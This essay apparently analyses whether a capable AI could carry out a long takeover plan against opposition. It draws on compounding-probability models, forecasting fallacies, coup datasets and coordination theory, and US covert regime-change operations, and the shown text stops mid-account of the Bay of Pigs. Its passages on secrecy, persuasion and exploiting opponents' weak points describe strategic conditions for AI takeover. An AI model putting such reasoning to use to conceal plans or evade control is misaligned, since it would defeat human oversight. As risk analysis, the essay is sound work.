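# How Reliably Capable Agents Carry Out Long Plans Against Opposition, and What This Means for AI Takeover

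## The question, and how the odds of a many-step plan are worked out

Many accounts of how artificial intelligence (AI) could take control away from people assume that a system far more intelligent than any person could work out a long series of steps towards some goal and carry them out, even though governments, companies and rival systems would stop it if they could. Sceptics reply that plans that long go wrong whoever makes them, and sooner when people resist. The disagreement is about a question much older than AI, which is how much a planner's ability can raise a plan's chance of success when each step is uncertain and others work against it.

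A *long-horizon plan* is a plan whose goal depends on many steps spread over months or years. An *adversarial social setting* is one in which other people or agents can notice a plan, refuse to help with it, or work against it. A *takeover attempt* is an effort by an AI system, or by people using one, to gain control that others could not reverse. In most accounts, it would be a long-horizon plan in an adversarial social setting. There is no record of AI takeovers, so the nearest evidence comes from coup attempts (illegal and overt attempts by soldiers or other state elites to unseat the sitting executive), covert efforts to change foreign governments, military campaigns, the Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru, very large construction projects, and forecasting tournaments. Present AI agents (programs built on language models that act over many steps) also provide evidence through their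 performance at technical work and among people.

All of this evidence is easy to misread without distinguishing *plan success*, which means reaching the goal in the way, time and cost planned, from *goal success*, which means reaching it at all. A government might try to remove a neighbouring ruler through a quiet palace revolt within a month, fail, and then succeed two years later by invading. That would be goal success without plan success. Someone who worries about takeover cares about goal success, so the observation that plans seldom survive intact is weaker evidence against takeover than it seems. It matters a great deal if the planner gets only one try, but much less if the planner can improvise.

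### Multiplying the steps

*Per-step reliability*, p, is the chance that one step of a plan succeeds, given that the earlier steps succeeded. If a plan has n steps, all necessary and all with the same p, and no failure can be repaired, the plan succeeds with probability pⁿ. *Compounding* is the fall in this probability as uncertain steps are added.

| Per-step reliability | Success over 20 steps | Success over 100 steps | Steps at which success falls below half |
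|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 12% | under 0.01% | 7 |
| 0.95 | 36% | 0.6% | 14 |
| 0.99 | 82% | 37% | 69 |
| 0.999 | 98% | 90% | 693 |

The last column follows a formula from *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025): the number of steps an agent can complete with probability s is ln(s)/ln(p). For s = ½ and p close to 1, this is about 0.69/(1−p), since ln(½) is about −0.69 and ln(p) is nearly −(1−p). Cutting the error rate tenfold therefore lengthens the feasible plan tenfold. Sinha and colleagues point out that compounding, usually cited as a reason for pessimism about long tasks, also magnifies small improvements. Going from 99% to 99.9% looks trivial on a test of single steps, but it lengthens the feasible plan from 69 steps to 693. Researchers who evaluate AI agents track a related quantity, the *time horizon*, which is the length of task, in human working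 time, at which a model succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50%.

This calculation is the one most favourable to ability, and it holds only to the extent that ability limits p. Suppose each step of a plan fails 5% of the time, and the planner's own mistakes account for four of those five percentage points. Eliminating those mistakes would raise p to 0.99, and the length at which the plan's chances fall below even would rise from 14 steps to 69. If the planner's mistakes account for only one point, and luck and other people's decisions account for the other four, eliminating the mistakes would raise p to only 0.96 and that length to only 17 steps.

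### Recovery

Few real plans end at the first failure. A *recoverable failure* is a failed step that the planner can retry or work around without ending the plan. Let r be the fraction of failures that the planner can retry once, with the same chance of success as before. A step then succeeds with probability p + (1−p)rp. For p = 0.9 and 20 steps, the plan succeeds 12% of the time when r = 0, 32% when r = 0.5, and 82% when r = 1. Being able to retry every failed step once therefore helps as much as cutting the first-try error rate from 10% to 1%.

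The formula assumes that the planner notices the failure at once, which is often untrue. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, use a slightly more detailed model in which a run is clean, contaminated by an error that can still be repaired, or past recovery. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of picking up an error, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of collapsing. About a tenth of runs survive 100 steps if errors are never repaired, and about six tenths do if each step brings a 25% chance of catching and repairing an error. These parameters are illustrative, but the paper also gives some idea of why repair is hard. Wang and colleagues had an AI model annotate 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence contradicting the mistake before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it.

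### Where multiplication misleads

Political scientists used this calculation long before AI researchers did. Wildavsky and Pressman (1973), in *Implementation*, studied a US federal programme to create jobs for the long-term unemployed in Oakland, California. They counted the points at which an official or body had to give clearance, multiplied the probabilities, and found that even under near-ideal conditions the chance of success fell sharply as clearances accumulated. The book's subtitle describes it as amazing that federal programmes work at all, but some do, which is a reason to doubt the calculation. Alexander (1989), in *Improbable Implementation*, re-examined the model and concluded that its result followed from its assumptions, that its probabilities had no empirical basis, and that it fitted only one special case of how programmes are carried out.

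Most of the error comes from assuming that the steps are independent. Suppose a delegation needs the same interpreter at twenty meetings, and there is a 90% chance she speaks the language well enough. Multiplying 0.9 by itself twenty times gives 12%, but the right answer is 90%, because once the first meeting succeeds, the other nineteen are no longer in doubt. The rule that always holds is to multiply the chance of the first step by the chance of the second *given that the first succeeded*, then by the chance of the third given both, and so on. Dependence can also make the overall chance lower than pⁿ, as when every step draws on the same budget or the same ally's patience.

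*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports that AI agents doing software engineering got a step wrong 40.4% of the time after an incorrect step and 3.0% of the time after a correct one. If those rates held throughout a run, about 4.8% of all steps would be wrong. Someone who knew only that average would put the chance of twenty correct steps in a row at 37%, but the true figure would be about 53%, because the mistakes would be concentrated in fewer runs. Some of this clustering may simply reflect hard tasks, on which agents make many errors. Sinha and colleagues ruled out that explanation in a simple experiment. They had models keep a running sum and planted wrong answers in the record of earlier turns, and the models' later accuracy fell. Models that reason at length before answering did not show the effect.

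Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) tested the independence assumption directly in *APIFlow-Bench*. They had 19 models carry out chains of up to twenty linked tasks on simulated web services, and compared the results with the product of the same models' success rates on the single tasks. For chains of two, the predicted and actual success rates were both 84%. For chains of twenty, excluding some task families that no model could pass at that length, the predicted rate was 41% and the actual rate was 74%. Part of the gap comes from the grading, which covered only the final task and the earlier results it depended on, so some steps were not strictly necessary. Wan and colleagues suggest that the rest comes from correlated competence, meaning that a model that handles the early part of a chain tends to handle the later part too.

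None of this makes long plans safe. The survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) treats independent compounding as a useful null model, or baseline for comparing results, rather than a law confirmed by experiments. It finds a split between runs that go fine and runs that derail badly, instead of steady decay, with no reliable way yet to predict which runs will derail.

### The multiple stage fallacy

In 2016 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, named the misuse of multiplication the "multiple-stage fallacy". An example is the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast of Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican nomination for US president. Silver listed six stages that Trump would have to pass, gave him at best a 50% chance at each, and arrived at about 2%. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of the six. Silver's method implied a 25% chance that he would pass the other two, while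 prediction markets put it at about 74%.

Yudkowsky's main complaint is that people multiply the odds they hold today, when they should use the odds they would hold after seeing every earlier stage succeed. A candidate who has survived four stages is stronger than the forecaster believed. Even people who know this rule tend to adjust too little, because imagining a surprise changes people's minds less than experiencing one. Forecasters also treat stages as necessary when a plan can succeed without them. *Multiple stage fallacy*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, gives the example of Trump, who won enough delegates in the fifth stage to make the sixth, a fight at the convention, unnecessary. Another problem is that people prefer middling probabilities. A forecaster who will not go above 90% for any stage can never give a twenty-stage plan more than about 12%.

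Yudkowsky advised against this style of reasoning altogether, and the critics who object to that advice have a point. The post's worst example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the odds that cryonics, the freezing of the dead for later revival, will work. Kaufman replied that the estimate did use conditional probabilities, that it left out other routes because one seemed far likelier than the rest, and that he would like to see more examples before anyone called the method a fallacy. A commenter on the post quoted a participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, who recalled that the top forecasters broke questions into stages all the time. The rule for multiplying conditional probabilities is a theorem, so one surprising primary election cannot refute it. Yudkowsky did identify reasons why the probabilities people multiply tend to be too low.

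The same weakness can inflate an estimate. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that this can happen when people list alternative routes to an event. Someone who names ten independent ways an event could happen, and gives each a modest-sounding 20%, is committed to an 89% chance that at least one occurs. Arguments that an AI would find some way to win often list routes like this, much as arguments that it would fail often list the many steps where it could go wrong.

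### The conjunction fallacy

People who judge a plan by hearing it told as a story err in the opposite direction from Silver. The chance that two things both happen can never exceed the chance of either one. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, named violations of this rule the *conjunction fallacy* and showed how readily people commit it. They described Linda, an outspoken former philosophy student concerned about social justice, and asked 142 students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement. 85% chose the second option, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

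Some of those students may have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist. That reading cannot explain another of the experiments, which is also more relevant to plans. In July 1982 Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. A separate group estimated the probability of a Soviet invasion of Poland *and* a suspension of relations. The average estimates (geometric means) were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events together. The invasion made the suspension easier to believe by giving it a cause, even though adding a second event could only lower the odds.

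Tversky and Kahneman concluded that imagining a plan as a scenario makes its success seem more likely than it is, because success is a single chain of steps that each look likely. A careful plan can be just as likely to fail, but that probability is spread over many separate mishaps, each too unlikely to be included in the scenario. Yudkowsky similarly warns in the essay *Conjunction Fallacy* that the details that make a futurist's prediction vivid also make it less probable.

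People thus tend to believe a detailed account of an AI takeover too readily, and to doubt a takeover too much when a sceptic gives them a numbered list of everything that must go right. Better arithmetic will not fix either error, because nobody knows the odds of each step in a plan that no one has tried. The alternative is to count whole attempts and use a *base rate*, which is the share of past attempts of a given kind that succeeded. The past cases counted are called the *reference class*. A base rate already includes the effects of correlations, repairs and unplanned detours. Its weakness is the *selection effect*, a distortion that arises because the attempts we observe are not a random sample of those that could have been made. Plotters who expect to fail mostly don't try, so the success rate of the plots that went ahead is a poor guide to how an average plot would have fared.

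### What opponents change

So far p has depended only on the planner and the task, as it would for someone building a bridge. When a plan has opponents, they can lower p once they notice it. Take the twenty-step plan with p = 0.95 and a 36% chance of success, and suppose that once opponents notice it, their countermeasures cut the reliability of every remaining step to 0.8. The plan's overall chance of success is then 15% if they notice after the fifteenth step, 6% if they notice after the tenth, and under 3% if they notice after the fifth. These figures are invented, but they show why secrecy can matter more to a planner than skill at any single step.

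Opponents also don't need to resist at every step. If all twenty steps are necessary, lowering one step's chance of success to 50% cuts the plan's chance from 36% to 19%, and a sensible opponent will look for the step where this is easiest. Opponents can also make failures harder to recover from. In the earlier example, where p stayed at 0.9, the plan's chance fell from 82% to 32% when only half of failures were recoverable instead of all of them. A visible failure may itself make recovery harder, since it shows opponents what to guard, and each retry gives someone another chance to notice.

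A capable planner still has an advantage here, because it can conceal more, foresee more of the countermeasures and keep other options open. But it has to guess what other people know and will decide, its opponents may be capable too, and any helper who makes a step easier might also reveal the plan. Being noticed can sometimes help, because people who become convinced that a plan will succeed may join it or stand aside, and then each visible success makes the next step easier.

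## Coups d'état: who succeeds and why

Coups are a natural place to start measuring success rates because there have been hundreds since 1950, the people in power had strong reasons to stop them, and most were over within days, so it is usually clear who won. The success rate still depends on what counts as an attempt and as a success, and those choices can change it by ten percentage points or more.

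### The base rate

Powell and Thyne's *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* merges 14 earlier lists and checks the entries against newspapers and other historical accounts. It counts 457 coup attempts, of which 227 (49.7%) succeeded, meaning that the perpetrators seized power and held it for at least seven days.

Powell and Thyne rejected about 810 of the 1,259 alleged coups that needed closer checking. They found no evidence that 171 of these had happened, and another 153 were rebel offensives rather than coups. In 167 more, nobody had openly tried to take power. Most of those 167 were plots and rumours, which Powell and Thyne deliberately left out because the press often misses them and governments sometimes invent them to justify repression.

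Powell and Thyne count a coup as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days, a threshold they admit is somewhat arbitrary. Soviet plotters kept President Mikhail Gorbachev from power for three days in August 1991, so their attempt counts as a failure. The next month Haiti's army overthrew President Jean-Bertrand Aristide, who returned to office three years later. That coup counts as a success under the rule, though the Council on Foreign Relations' *Coups and Other Irregular Leadership Changes* classes it as reversed. Holding power for a week is a much weaker test than gaining control that others could not reverse.

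Other researchers have counted different events as coups. *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy* (Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz, 2021) compares its list with five others, including those of Monty and Donna Marshall, the political scientists Naunihal Singh and Erica De Bruin, and the Cline Center, a research institute at the University of Illinois.

| List | Years | Attempts | Successes | Success rate |
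|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Bruin | 1950–2017 | 409 | 207 | 51% |
| Singh | 1950–2000 | 471 | 238 | 51% |
| Powell and Thyne | 1950–2017 | 475 | 235 | 49% |
| Albrecht and colleagues | 1950–2017 | 477 | 229 | 48% |
| Cline Center, military coups only | 1946–2005 | 511 | 227 | 44% |
| Marshall and Marshall | 1950–2017 | 530 | 210 | 40% |

The Marshalls' list has 80 more failures than Powell and Thyne's for the same years but 25 fewer successes, so a more thorough search for failed attempts cannot fully explain the difference. The lists are also not independent. According to the Center for Systemic Peace's *Coup Data Codebook 2015*, the Marshalls checked theirs against Powell and Thyne's in 2011 and added some cases as a result. Lists with similar totals can also include different events. Albrecht and colleagues dropped 34 of Powell and Thyne's events and added 37 others, partly because they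 required plotters to hold power for ten days and left out attempts led by civilians.

An updated version of Powell and Thyne's list, which *coups and regimes* uses, has 491 attempts, of which 245 succeeded, still almost exactly half. Recent attempts have had mixed results. An elite army unit ousted Madagascar's president in October 2025, according to Intelpoint's *While Sudan records the highest coup attempts in Africa*. Soldiers took over Guinea-Bissau that November and promised to return power to civilians within a year, but allAfrica's *Guinée Bissau* (2026) describes a military transition that was still under way when that deadline passed. A coup in Benin in 2025 was reversed.

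Soldiers attacked key sites in Niger's capital on 29 August 2026. Ehigiator (2026), in *Gunshots, Explosions Rock Presidential Palace, Airport in Failed Coup*, reports that they tried to enter the presidential palace and that state television went off air for just over an hour. The presidential guard drove them back from the palace and, with Russian help, retook an air base. ABC News called the attack a mutiny in the headline of *Inside the 24-hour mutiny that threatened Niger's ruling junta* (2026), and some lists of coups exclude mutinies. Powell and Thyne provisionally added it to theirs as a coup attempt the same day. They have announced substantial revisions to their whole dataset, so any total for 2026 is provisional.

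The largest count is the Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, which covers 1945 to early 2026 and has 472 realized coups, 408 attempted coups and 281 conspiracies. The success rate is 54% without the conspiracies and 41% with them. Including plots that never became open attempts therefore affects the success rate more than nearly any other choice of definition.

### Insiders and outsiders

Coup attempts succeed about half the time on average, but success depends heavily on who is plotting. Albrecht and colleagues separated attempts by *elite officers*, who belong to the political leadership, such as defence ministers, chiefs of staff and members of ruling juntas, from attempts by *combat officers*, who serve in the army without sharing in political power. Elite officers succeeded in 76.4% of their attempts and combat officers in 29%.

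Albrecht and colleagues distinguish elite coups from combat officers' coups by the leaders' political position rather than their rank. Gamal Abdel Nasser was a colonel when he led the Egyptian coup of 1952, which they class as a combat officers' coup even though a general took part. He was still a colonel when he pushed the same general aside in 1954, but they class that coup as an elite one because by then he sat on the ruling junta. Combat officers led 60% of attempts in their data, whereas *Coup leaders* (Eschenauer-Engler and Herre, 2026), which sorts leaders by rank, finds that high-ranking officers are the largest group.

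Niger has recently had one coup attempt of each kind, and both fit the pattern, though two cases are weak evidence. General Abdourahamane Tchiani commanded the presidential guard when he overthrew the elected president in 2023. The soldiers who tried and failed to remove Tchiani in 2026 reportedly included junior officers and troops from the front line, according to Salah Ben Hammou, a scholar of coups, in allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026).

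Because of this gap, the overall success rate can change even if each group's odds stay the same. Combat officers have made two thirds of the attempts since 2000. If each group kept its long-run success rate, this change in who attempts coups would by itself lower the average from 48% to 45%.

The gap is surprising because majors and colonels command the fighting units, while a chief of staff commands mostly through other people. If coups were small battles, majors and colonels should succeed most often.

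### Coups as coordination games

To explain why coups succeed or fail, Singh's book *Seizing Power* (2014) draws on interviews with Ghanaian officers who had lived through coups on one side or the other. Most said they had picked the side more likely to win, for their own sake and their soldiers', and that their political beliefs had little to do with the choice. Singh rejects the older views that a coup is like a battle, which the more skilful and better-armed side wins, or like an election among officers, who back the side they agree with.

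Singh argues that when a coup begins, most of the army is on neither side. Each officer must choose without knowing who will win, and he may lose his career or his life if he chooses wrongly. Both sides hope to govern the country afterwards, so neither wants a civil war. Each officer therefore cares more about ending up on the same side as the others than about which side that is. Singh models this with the battle of the sexes, a standard game theory problem in which two people want to spend the evening together but disagree about where to go.

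For example, suppose an officer prefers the government. Being on the winning side is worth 3 to him if the government wins and 2 if the coup wins, and being on the losing side is worth nothing. If he thinks the coup's chance of winning is q, joining it is worth 2q and staying loyal is worth 3(1−q), so he joins if q is above 60%. An officer who prefers the coup, with the values reversed, joins if q is above 40%. If every officer puts q at 35%, none of them join, even those who prefer the coup, but if they all put it at 65%, they all join, even those who prefer the government. The officers' preferences and each side's military strength are the same in both cases. Both beliefs are self-fulfilling, because the coup fails if no one joins and wins if everyone does.

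Plotters therefore need to make their victory look certain. This would explain why they so often seize radio and television stations first, and Singh argues that what they broadcast matters as much as holding the station. Claiming that the rest of the army has already joined helps them more than a speech about the justice of their cause. It would also explain why coups shed so little blood, since officers who expect to lose have no reason to sacrifice their soldiers, and why senior officers succeed, since they have the connections and authority to shape what everyone else expects.

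Firepower still limits which coups can succeed. Baker, Eltokhy and Guo (2026), in *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change*, measure a government's strength by the share of potential participants needed to bring it down. A coup is bound to succeed if the government would fall with no one taking part, and bound to fail if the government could survive everyone taking part. Between these extremes, the outcome depends on what potential participants expect to happen. In their data, which count at most one coup a year for each country, 71 of the 82 attempts with broad support succeeded, while all 198 attempts classed as conspiratorial failed. The second figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the failures were probably built into the classification. The paper takes the conspiratorial label from the Cline Center's data, where conspiracies and realized coups are separate categories. The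 first figure does not show that broad support causes success, because people also join coups that are already winning.

### Moscow, August 1991

In Singh's most striking case, the stronger side lost. The plotters against Gorbachev had the support of the senior military leadership. Their main opponent was Boris Yeltsin, the president of Russia, which was then still a Soviet republic. His supporters held the parliament building with far less force. On the battle view the plotters should have won, and the success rate of coups by senior officers also suggests that they would.

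In *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, a review of Singh's book, the historian Danny Orbach (2017) writes that neither side could silence the other, but Yeltsin's side used the media better. It spread the story, much of it untrue, that the plotters were decrepit old generals whom officers and soldiers were abandoning in large numbers. The plotters themselves came to doubt that their troops would obey them. They called off a planned attack on the parliament at the last moment, and the coup collapsed soon afterwards. The Soviet Union, which they had been trying to preserve, dissolved that December.

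In terms of the invented example, q fell among the plotters as well as among the officers they needed. But the case does not separate belief from force as cleanly as Singh would like. The plotters were stronger only if their soldiers would have fired on the parliament, and nobody knows whether they would have, because the plotters never gave the order. Yeltsin's campaign may have misled the plotters about their own army, or it may have given them an accurate picture of it. Either way, they could not use their advantage in tanks without other people's cooperation.

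### Berlin, Turkey and the limits of persuasion

Orbach accepts the core of Singh's theory but thinks Singh claims too much for it. Singh's data begin in 1950, so they leave out the coups of interwar Europe, China and Japan, and seven of the eight cases Singh studies in depth come from Ghana. Orbach also disputes the claim that ideology doesn't matter, citing the attempt to kill Hitler and seize power in Berlin on 20 July 1944.

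Early that afternoon, while Hitler's fate was still uncertain, the conspirators influenced many officers by assuring them that the whole army had joined the plot. But they failed to take the radio stations. Later that day the propaganda minister, Joseph Goebbels, announced on the radio that Hitler was alive, and even people who had supported the plot began to desert it. So far this is what Singh would expect. Orbach argues that the news mattered so much because both sides assumed that German soldiers, steeped in Nazi ideology, would not follow their generals against a living Hitler. The conspirators kept claiming universal support, but the claim no longer sounded credible.

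Singh could reply that ideology works here by changing what officers expect of one another, which is still coordination. That seems right, but if loyalties that took years to form determine which claims people believe, plotters cannot create whatever expectations they like.

The Turkish rebels of July 2016 seized the state broadcaster and used it to announce that they had won. But they had failed to kill or silence President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, who addressed the country through an aide's iPhone. Crowds surrounded the rebels' tanks, and all the major opposition parties condemned the coup. Orbach concludes that one broadcast can no longer decide a coup's outcome in a country with so many channels, and that Singh was wrong to dismiss street protest. The Council on Foreign Relations worries that false information, some of it made with AI, could instead strengthen plotters within hours.

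In The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, political scientist Beth Rabinowitz raises the deeper problem that Singh's theory may be hard to refute. Singh can explain a failed broadcast by faulting the message, as with Hugo Chávez's attempt in Venezuela, which had wide support but put out a garbled statement. The theory becomes circular if it judges messages by whether they worked. Rabinowitz also suspects that the underlying cause may be that the army already regards the government as illegitimate, which could make it easier for plotters to reach a studio and to be believed once they are there.

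These objections mostly don't undermine Singh's explanation of the gap between insiders and outsiders, but they show that persuasive skill alone has limits. In Moscow, Berlin and Turkey, the defenders won partly by reaching the same audience with a more credible story. A persuasive planner would still have to overcome rivals who can also make their case, and a chief of staff's advantage comes from relationships and authority built up over a career.

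### When plotters decide to strike

The success rate may also reflect a selection effect, which would make it less reliable as a forecast. Capozza (2026) writes in *When Coups Win* that coups don't happen at random, because plotters move as soon as their prospects justify the risk of being hanged.

The threshold is easy to derive. Let p be the plotters' chance of success, G what they gain if they succeed, and L what they lose if they fail, with both measured against waiting. Compared with waiting, acting is worth pG − (1−p)L on average. This is positive when pG > (1−p)L. Adding pL to both sides gives p(G+L) > L, so plotters should act when

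p > L/(G+L).

The threshold is 50% if the gain from success (G) equals the loss from failure (L), 75% if the loss is three times the gain, and 25% if the gain is three times the loss. Baker and colleagues reach the same formula for a participant undecided about joining.

Because success and failure are measured against waiting, desperate plotters can rationally attempt coups that will probably fail. Suppose a general values success at +100, failure at −100 and an uneventful career at 0. The chance of success needed to justify a coup is then 50%. If the general learns that a purge is coming, which makes waiting worth −60, success is 160 better than waiting and failure only 40 worse, so the threshold drops to 20%.

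If plotters strike as soon as p reaches the threshold, their success rate will equal L/(G+L), however strong the governments they attack. Capozza argues that this is why the observed rate has stayed near one half while attempts have become much rarer. Baker and colleagues also find that attempts have declined over time while the success rate has been fairly stable. In Powell and Thyne's original data, the rate was between 46% and 56% in every region except Europe, which had only 12 attempts.

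The same reasoning gives a second explanation of the gap between insiders and outsiders: insiders may wait for better odds because they have more to lose relative to what they could gain. If each group struck exactly at its threshold, a success rate of 76.4% would mean that elite officers stood to lose about 3.2 times as much as they stood to gain. For combat officers, at 29%, the ratio would be about 0.4. That is plausible, because a defence minister already has power and comfort to lose, while a frustrated captain could end up ruling the country. Singh's explanation could also be right, since senior officers might be both better at coordinating and choosier about when to act, and we can't tell from success rates alone how much each contributes.

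Capozza's argument is too simple in some respects. A coup's chance of success, p, can jump past the threshold instead of rising to it gradually, as when a president goes abroad or loses a war. If opportunities came at random, with every value of p equally likely, and plotters took only those above one half, they would succeed 75% of the time. An observed rate of one half would then suggest that plotters have a lower threshold or overrate their chances. Because plotters act on their own estimate of p, we cannot tell from outcomes alone whether they knowingly accepted even odds or wrongly thought they had an 80% chance.

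Coup success rates also differ more between countries than a single threshold would allow. *coups and regimes* cites Venezuela, where all 13 attempts failed. If each attempt had had an even chance of succeeding, that would happen about once in 8,000 times. Venezuela is an extreme example, picked from many countries, but it suggests that traits of the government or the plotters still affect the success rate.

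### Reading the base rate

The success rate of one half covers only the coups that plotters chose to attempt. In Baker and colleagues' data, attempts occurred in about 8% of country-years (one country observed for one year). In the other 92%, potential plotters may have held back because their chances looked poor. Someone who tried to overthrow a government picked at random would therefore probably succeed much less than half the time.

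The figure doesn't set an upper limit on ability either. If some officers became much better at planning coups while G and L stayed the same, they would find more moments at which p passed the threshold, so they would make more attempts, and their success rate might hardly change. A capable plotter able to wait might instead wait for better odds, and would then try less often but succeed in a larger share of attempts. We can't infer plotters' skill from their success rate without knowing how many opportunities they turned down.

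Governments that fear a coup also choose to take precautions, such as setting up rival security forces. Baker and colleagues found that these measures tended to be found in weaker regimes. They suggest that governments take these precautions because they are in danger, in which case a simple comparison would make useful defences look harmful. *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts* tries to account for plotters' choice of whether to act by estimating two linked equations, one for whether an attempt happens and one for whether it succeeds. This is better than treating attempts as random, though it depends on assumptions about cases where no coup was attempted.

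Powell and Thyne's list also leaves out plots that end before an overt attempt, while the plotters are still finding allies, sounding them out without being reported and agreeing on a time. The Cline Center's data include some of these conspiracies. Of its 1,161 recorded events, 76% reached an open attempt, and 54% of those succeeded, which gives the 41% mentioned earlier. The true share of serious plots that succeed may be a good deal lower, because plots abandoned in secret leave no record. Plots invented by governments cause the opposite error, since counting them as real makes the recorded share too low. The familiar success rate of one half applies to plotters who have already kept their secret long enough to act and have decided that their odds are good enough.

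## American covert attempts to change foreign governments

Most coup plotters have few resources and only one chance. During the Cold War the United States had plenty of money, a worldwide intelligence service and better technology than nearly every government it tried to remove. It also tried dozens of times, so it could have learned from its mistakes. If advantages like these make long plans against opponents much more reliable, the American record should show it.

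### Counting the attempts

Lindsey O'Rourke's *Covert Regime Change* (2018) has the fullest list of these attempts. O'Rourke, a political scientist, searched the US National Archives, presidential libraries and other collections for declassified documents, and included a case only if she could support it with at least three primary sources. She counted an attempt as covert if the United States did not publicly acknowledge its role, and as successful if the people it backed came to power during the mission, whether or not American help was the reason.

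By these rules, the United States made 64 covert attempts between 1947 and 1989, and 25 of them (39%) succeeded. It also made six overt attempts, and four succeeded. Six cases are too few to show much about whether acting openly helps. Even if it made no difference, six attempts drawn at random from all 70 would include at least four successes nearly one time in five.

O'Rourke counts whole campaigns against a country, not single operations. The three coups that the United States encouraged in Guatemala in 1954 count as one success, and a campaign whose first plan collapsed still counts as a success if a later plan worked. The 39% is therefore closer to the share of goals achieved than to the share of individual plans that worked, which was probably lower.

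O'Rourke said in an interview on the podcast Book Club with Jeffrey Sachs that she probably did not find every case. The missing ones could be successes that stayed secret. She doubts there are many, because the CIA's internal file on its potentially incriminating activities, which covers the 1950s to the 1970s, contained no case she had missed. Even ten hidden successes would raise the success rate only to 47%.

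### Strong partners and weak ones

Success depended heavily on the method.

| Method | Campaigns | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backing a party or candidate in an election | 16 | 12 | 75% |
| Sponsoring a coup | 13 | 9 | 69% |
| Encouraging a democratic revolution | 8 | 4 | 50% |
| Supporting dissidents, often armed | 35 | 4 | 11% |
| Assassination | 3 | 0 | 0% |

Some campaigns used several methods, so the rows add up to more than 64. The differences probably depend less on the methods than on how strong America's partners already were. In France, Italy and Japan, the parties that received American money were already ahead in the polls. In Poland, the Solidarity movement had more than nine million members before American aid began. O'Rourke thinks some of these partners would have won anyway. American help seems to have mattered more in Chile's 1964 election, where the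 United States paid over half of the winning candidate's campaign costs.

Dissident groups were usually weak, so they needed far more help. Supporting dissidents brought down a government without another method only in Afghanistan and Chad, and the Afghan campaign cost more than $6.6 billion in the 1980s.

The United States could not easily make up for a weak partner by spending more, because large operations are hard to hide. Herbert Weisshart, a CIA officer who worked on several operations against communist governments, estimated a 50% chance that security forces had penetrated an anti-Soviet cell of ten people. If every member carried the same independent risk, that risk was about 7%, and the chance that a group of thirty had been penetrated would be about 88%. In more than 70% of its interventions, the United States faced public accusations of meddling at the time.

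Secrecy also made the plans worse. Officials gave instructions in euphemisms that subordinates had to interpret, and few people who might have challenged a plan saw it. When the press exposed an operation, the US government often abandoned both the operation and the people who had joined it. Target governments could protect themselves with little effort by putting loyalists in key posts and setting up rival security services.

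### Iran, August 1953

In 1953 the CIA, working with British intelligence, set out to replace Iran's prime minister, Mohammad Mosaddegh, with General Fazlollah Zahedi. According to the website roosevelt.nl, the plan combined propaganda, staged unrest and pressure on the Shah, Iran's monarch, to dismiss Mosaddegh and appoint Zahedi. For the plan to work, the Shah had to sign the decrees, the plotters had to keep the plan secret until officers had served the dismissal and taken control of the capital, and the army had to accept Zahedi.

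The plan failed at the second step. Someone warned Mosaddegh, whose forces arrested key conspirators on the night of 15–16 August, and the Shah fled the country. On 18 August CIA headquarters cabled that operations against Mosaddegh "should be discontinued", according to RallyPoint's *64 years later CIA finally releases details of Iranian coup*. Kermit Roosevelt, the CIA officer in charge in Tehran, reportedly refused. O'Rourke quotes a telegram in which Roosevelt asked to proceed despite the "slight remaining chance of success".

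*The Shah Is Victorious*, a chapter of the CIA's internal history of the coup, reports that the next morning several Tehran newspapers printed the Shah's decree appointing Zahedi, and that most of them added an invented interview in which Zahedi claimed to lead the only legal government. Crowds, some of them probably hired, came out for the Shah, army units joined them, and Mosaddegh's government fell that day.

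The plotters could recover from the failure because they had lost little beyond surprise and some of their officers. Zahedi was still free, the CIA still had its contacts in the press, and the decree still existed. The decree had failed to remove Mosaddegh quietly, but it could still persuade soldiers and civilians that Zahedi was the lawful prime minister. Under Singh's theory of coups, that kind of message should work. The plotters achieved their goal a day after headquarters had judged the effort lost, even though their original plan had failed.

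The CIA's share of the credit is harder to judge. Donald Wilber wrote the agency's internal history, *Overthrow of Premier Mossadeq of Iran* (1969), in March 1954, and Gasiorowski (2000) notes that he had helped plan the coup and overseen its propaganda. In the chapter on the failed attempt, the CIA's *The First Try*, Wilber concedes that the participants' early accounts differed too widely to establish the exact order of events. Corrigan writes in *The Battle for Iran*, another CIA history, that most of the correspondence about the operation was lost when files were destroyed in 1962. Roosevelt's improvisation may have been decisive, or royalist officers and crowds may have been ready to act without it.

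### The Bay of Pigs, April 1961

On 17 April 1961 about 1,400 Cuban exiles, trained by the CIA, landed at the Bay of Pigs to overthrow Fidel Castro. The plan required air strikes to first destroy Castro's small air force on the ground. The exiles then had to take and hold a beachhead, receive ammunition by ship, and last long enough for Cubans to rise up or for a rival government to establish itself. If that failed, they were supposed to escape to the mountains and fight as guerrillas. The United States had to be able to deny its part throughout.

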